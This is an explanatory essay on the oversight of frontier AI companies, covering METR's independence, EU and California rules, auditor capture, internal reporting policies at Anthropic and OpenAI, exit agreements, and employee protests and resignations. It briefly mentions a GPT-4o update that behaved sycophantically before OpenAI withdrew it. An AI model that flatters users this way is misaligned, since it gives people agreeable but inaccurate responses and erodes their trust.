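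The blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

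Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The claim that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to reconcile with METR's record. METR rejected Anthropic's main evidence in May and questioned its threshold in November, although both times it agreed that the overall risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

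### What laws and public commitments require

The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to assign responsibility for checking whether their risk management works and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that companies may have either employees or an outside firm do the checking. The code also asks for independent outside testing of the most capable models, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable, but it gives companies little reason to help create more evaluators.

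California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use as well as release. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

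Penalties for broken promises can encourage companies to promise less. For example, a company could replace the easily broken rule that "the board will review every release" with "the board may review releases as appropriate," which is almost impossible to break. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework focuses on legal obligations.

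Anthropic has a similar second document. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it was weaker than the company's main policy and contained nothing binding on internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility. Both can be right, because the flexibility a rule gives the company also makes it hard for a regulator to enforce.

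The newest commitments are voluntary. Anthropic says that in September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

If a company hires an auditor before anyone has set common standards, the auditor can only check whether the company follows its own rules. An evaluator may test whether a model can attack a computer network, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its procedure after seeing the result. Because the pledge allows either, a company could keep it by working only with evaluators and never being audited.

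### Capture, scarce expertise and speed

Reviewers who depend on a company for fees or access have a reason to be lenient, and may not notice that they are. There is strong evidence of this from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

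AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and an independent body could assign the reviewers. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because honest experts can disagree much more about a model's risk than about the smoke from a chimney. Still, a second team could rerun some of the tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

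Even without a fund, a company could promise its reviewers access for a fixed term and announce if it ended that access early. It could also avoid reviewers that sell it other services or earn money from its products. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

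Outside expertise is scarce because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was later one of Anthropic's first trustees and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. These connections do not suggest that anyone acted improperly. In such a small field, a strict ban on past connections would exclude many of the best reviewers. A more practical rule would require reviewers to disclose their connections and wait a year or two before reviewing a former employer. Companies can also reserve specialists for model-level work and have ordinary auditors check access controls, minutes and approvals.

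Outside reviewers need good security too, since they hold several companies' secrets. METR reported two incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Speed is the hardest of these problems. METR's review of one section of the February Risk Report took about nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May, and by then customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months. The August edition covered models up to 15 July, but METR's finding that those models might have crossed an early warning threshold did not appear until 5 November, almost four months later. A company could reduce the delay by giving reviewers its draft analysis during testing and agreeing in advance which kinds of information it will redact. Embedded evaluators may help most, because they can raise a concern on the day they see the evidence, but they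 can't make the company wait. At Anthropic, that decision would still belong to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

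## How employees raise concerns and what protects them

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, but the company's thousands of own employees see far more of what happens there. Most other checks depend on what employees pass on. An OpenAI director learned about the Bing tests in India from an employee, and the public learned about them from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company.

Companies seem to benefit when staff speak up. Researchers at George Washington University examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies and found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. This does not prove that reports prevent fines, because a well-run company may both welcome complaints and break fewer laws. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff who report problems, cites the research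 in *AI Companies* as part of a campaign for AI developers to publish their reporting policies.

### Why people stay silent

An employee who reports a problem bears the risk personally, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Suppose an engineer at Wren owns $2 million of the company's stock and thinks there is a 10% chance that reporting a fault in the email assistant will cost her all of it. Her expected loss is $200,000, and the customers who avoid a rent increase because of her report will never hear of her.

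Employees who raise concerns may fear other kinds of retaliation besides dismissal. In an anonymous survey by AIWI, one employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A manager can give someone duller work without mentioning the concern they raised. AIWI also interviewed current and former staff and contractors at frontier developers, many of whom did not know or understand how to report a problem. One former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took a training course on reporting.

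Other employees stay quiet out of loyalty. Many joined their company because they thought it was more careful than its rivals, and they may worry that a scandal would help those rivals. Some employees are unsure whether they have seen a violation. OpenAI's testers thought the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but it is hard to say how odd a model must feel before someone should file a report. Confidentiality agreements make this harder to judge, because an employee cannot show the evidence to a friend outside the company and ask for an opinion.

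Lawyers who represent whistleblowers often advise against reporting internally first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator that pays rewards for useful reports. About 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first gone to their employer, but people who reported internally first accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases.

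The second figure is less alarming when read alongside the first. If the 75% held for all whistleblowers and 20 in every 100 suffered retaliation, 19 of the 75 who reported internally (about 25%) would suffer it, compared with one of the 25 who went straight to the regulator (4%). But the 75% covers only people whose reports succeeded, and the share among all whistleblowers may be different. If it were 95%, the risk would be the same for both groups.

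### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, and so risked losing stock he had already earned. It was worth $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes what followed.

People who signed the agreement could not mention that it existed, so outsiders did not know about it. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people signed. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in *Vox*. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested stock, which is stock they had already earned. He apologised and said he had not known about the clause. *Vox* then reported that senior leaders, including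 Altman, had approved it.

OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled any vested stock. If that is true, the threat of losing stock was enough to keep people quiet for years. The company promised to remove the ban on criticising it from its standard exit agreements and to release people who had already signed, unless the ban was mutual. Only five people have publicly confirmed their release.

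Anthropic had used similar terms in severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. Both companies acted voluntarily, so another developer could still write such a clause.

That month, OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they argued that the company's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made staff give up any reward for doing so. The SEC has not announced any action.

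### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic published its Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. Anthropic says it sent staff a revised version in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. An engineer might notice, for example, that the filters against biological weapons are not running on some conversations, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

The engineer first has to decide whether this breaks the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of that document. Matters such as harassment and fraud fall under other policies, which Anthropic had not published by December 2025. The revision lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is probably its most useful change, since an engineer who is unsure can ask without accusing anyone.

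If the answer is yes, the engineer can file a report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system, or use one of the channels Anthropic added in 2026. The software can hide the engineer's name, but only three people had access to the filter's records, so others could still guess who filed the report. The ban on retaliation therefore matters more here than anonymity.

Under the December version, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. The 2025 edition of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to investigate reports, correct confirmed breaches, and regularly tell the board of directors about substantial cases. The officer knows the rules better than almost anyone, but he also shares the right to approve releases, so a report that a release broke the policy may be about his own decision.

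Reports about the officer's conduct go instead to the president, Daniela Amodei. This works for a complaint about Kaplan alone. But a complaint about a decision he made with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go to the chief executive's sister and fellow founder. A director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better recipient. Anthropic can judge its new channels partly by whether staff would trust one of them with a complaint about Dario Amodei.

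According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. That commitment would be easier to check if Anthropic published yearly totals of reports, especially if it included how many people left the company within a year of making one.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers much more than Anthropic's, and has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns.

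| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, bullying, deliberately breaking a safety policy | Weak safeguards, a gap in testing, failure to follow the Preparedness Framework |
| Who examines it | Usually investigators from compliance, employee relations or security | The compliance team, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or a company policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
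| Timing | A reply within two working days and an update within 30 days, in normal circumstances | Notice when the review ends |
| Where it may go next | A manager, for discipline; sometimes the board's audit committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee |

OpenAI staff can use an anonymous "Integrity Line" for either kind of report. Separating the two kinds makes sense because a dispute about safety is often an honest disagreement in which nobody has done wrong. But OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation", and the review may end once it is clear that the proper people took part in the decision. Such a review would have done little about the GPT-4o update, because the decision-makers had already heard the testers' doubts.

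The policy defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable, but a manager who wanted to punish someone would claim to be doing exactly that. Compliance staff may contact people 30 to 45 days after certain investigations end, including those into retaliation, to ask whether anyone is treating them badly, but a poor performance review could easily come later.

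AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published, and judges that it at least partly addresses eight of 13 earlier recommendations. Its gaps include the lack of an appeal process and of a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It is also unclear whether an employee could enforce the policy's ban on retaliation in court where no existing law applies. OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down.

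Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published full whistleblowing policies by December 2025. AIWI notes that the Future of Life Institute rated companies on whether they state explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety problems. Only Anthropic got ten out of ten, while OpenAI and Google got seven, and Meta and xAI got zero.

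### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the *Vox* article, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to support open criticism and to create anonymous channels for reporting risks. Whistleblowers Blog's *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* says these channels would reach boards and regulators. The fourth and most controversial request was that companies not punish staff who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

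OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its Integrity Line, which it had opened that April. It has since largely met the first request and partly met the request for anonymous reporting, but it has not accepted the fourth. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

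OpenAI has a fair reason for this, because an employee could be mistaken about a risk, and a document that proves a model is dangerous may also help someone misuse it. But if the company alone decides what is secret, it can also hide evidence of its own failures. An independent body with security clearance could receive the evidence and decide what the public needs to know. Until such a body exists, government agencies are the main outside recipients, and an employee's protection depends on whether the law covers the report.

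### What the law protects

Most US whistleblower laws protect private-sector employees only when they report a breach of the law, and many AI risks don't involve one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack and warned the government. Koch leads AIWI, so he is an advocate as well as an expert.

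California's SB 53 has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, and who report this to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power over the problem. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

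SB 53, California's AI law, protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments. A salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing a model may have no protection under SB 53, although other Californian law protects employees who report crimes and breaches of regulations. OpenAI's policy covers more people, since anyone who works for the company can use its anonymous reporting line.

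SB 53 also protects these employees when they report that a company has broken the act, for example by not following its published safety framework. Vague frameworks therefore also leave staff with fewer violations they can safely report.

Federal proposals would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same rules. Both measures would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. The amendment would also cover contractors. A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. None had become law by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to improve them.

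Even under a better law, it would be hard to prove why an employee was dismissed. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she raised. She denies the discrimination. In such disputes, SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

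### Project Maven and Timnit Gebru at Google

Staff can also pressure a company outside its official channels. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and within days it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

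The protesters had a clear demand that their employer could meet, and skills that competitors wanted. Their petition changed one decision and Google's rules at the time, but it gave staff no power over later rules. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and what their objections were, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity.

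Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and described parts of the email as inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, said the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that reviewers had received it only a day before the deadline. Members of her team answered that Google routinely approved papers at such short notice.

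More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distress the episode caused, and Google later changed how it reviewed research, but Gebru did not return. In February 2021 the company dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of its systems. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru.

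It is not publicly known whether the objections to the paper were sincere, but the same managers controlled both its publication and the author's job. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in such cases: executives lose enthusiasm for a safety or ethics team, its funding shrinks, some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation.

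### The letter and resignations of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the Maven petitioners, they wanted something that no single employer could provide, so the letter's effect is harder to trace. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown under a similar title, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. The letter may have made it easier for these executives to support a slowdown publicly.

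Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September in a series of posts, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

Coxon complained that the safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners".

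The most striking reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was speaking for himself. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. An executive who can say this publicly and keep his job has more freedom than people leaving OpenAI had before 2024, but that freedom does not necessarily change what the company does.

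David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Simon (2026) interviewed him for NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted the kind of care taken at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

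Trial and error worked tolerably well for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. It is much harder to defend for a model whose first failure could be a disaster, and Robinson argued that the failures are growing with the models' abilities.

Reporting policies offer little to someone like Coxon or Robinson. Compliance staff can investigate a missing test, but they cannot rule that the company's whole strategy is reckless. An ordinary employee has to take that argument to the board or the public, and resigning is one of the few ways to get either to listen.

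### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October, in *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff in general to quit. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had endorsed the "right to warn" letter and has long warned about AI's risks. He also runs LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI it hopes will be safer, so he has a stake in where such people work.

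The case for leaving is that safety researchers help a company attract staff, customers and trust even when their advice changes little, and the company cannot quickly replace them. People who leave can speak more freely and work for evaluators such as METR, which are short of experts.

The case for staying depends on what the researchers would have caught. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers, each with an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular dangerous fault. The chance that at least one notices is about 88%. It falls to 86% if one researcher leaves and to 65% if ten leave. One person can therefore resign with little effect on safety, but the departure of many of the most careful people could do real harm unless it also slowed the company down or led to regulation. The company might instead replace them with people who worry less.

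Former employees also lose access to internal evidence, and their inside knowledge of AI goes out of date within months. Kokotajlo refused the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. Leaving can even add a competitor to the AI race, as when a group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

Neel Nanda, who signed the "right to warn" letter, stayed at Google DeepMind and leads a team that studies how models work internally. Of the other signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, while Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run non-profits. Nanda's case is evidence that employees can speak up without ending their careers, although Google may treat a well-known researcher better than a junior engineer.

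Whether an employee with unresolved concerns should resign probably depends on the job. Someone who can delay a release, or who reports directly to a board committee, gives up much more influence by leaving than someone whose warnings go unanswered and whose reports mainly reassure customers. Deciding in advance what would justify resigning, such as a launch over a written objection, would help because each small compromise makes the next one easier to accept.

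### Staff have interests too

Employees have their own interests and values, so they don't represent the public neutrally. Their stock gains value when the company grows, and at OpenAI in 2023, staff with a large share sale approaching helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. A call for every company to slow down can also suit employees of the leading companies, because it may preserve their lead. Even a sincere petition reflects the values of well-paid engineers, and many voters would have disagreed with the Google staff who opposed working for the Pentagon.

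There is more reason to take a warning seriously when the person giving it stands to lose money. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its stock, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. Neither had an obvious financial reason to exaggerate. A sacrifice like this is evidence that someone is sincere, but it isn't evidence that they are right, and a dramatic resignation can still bring fame, donations or a new job.

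Evidence that others can check is more useful than a guess about motives. Kokotajlo's account of the tests in India mattered because a reporter could check it with Microsoft, which eventually confirmed it.
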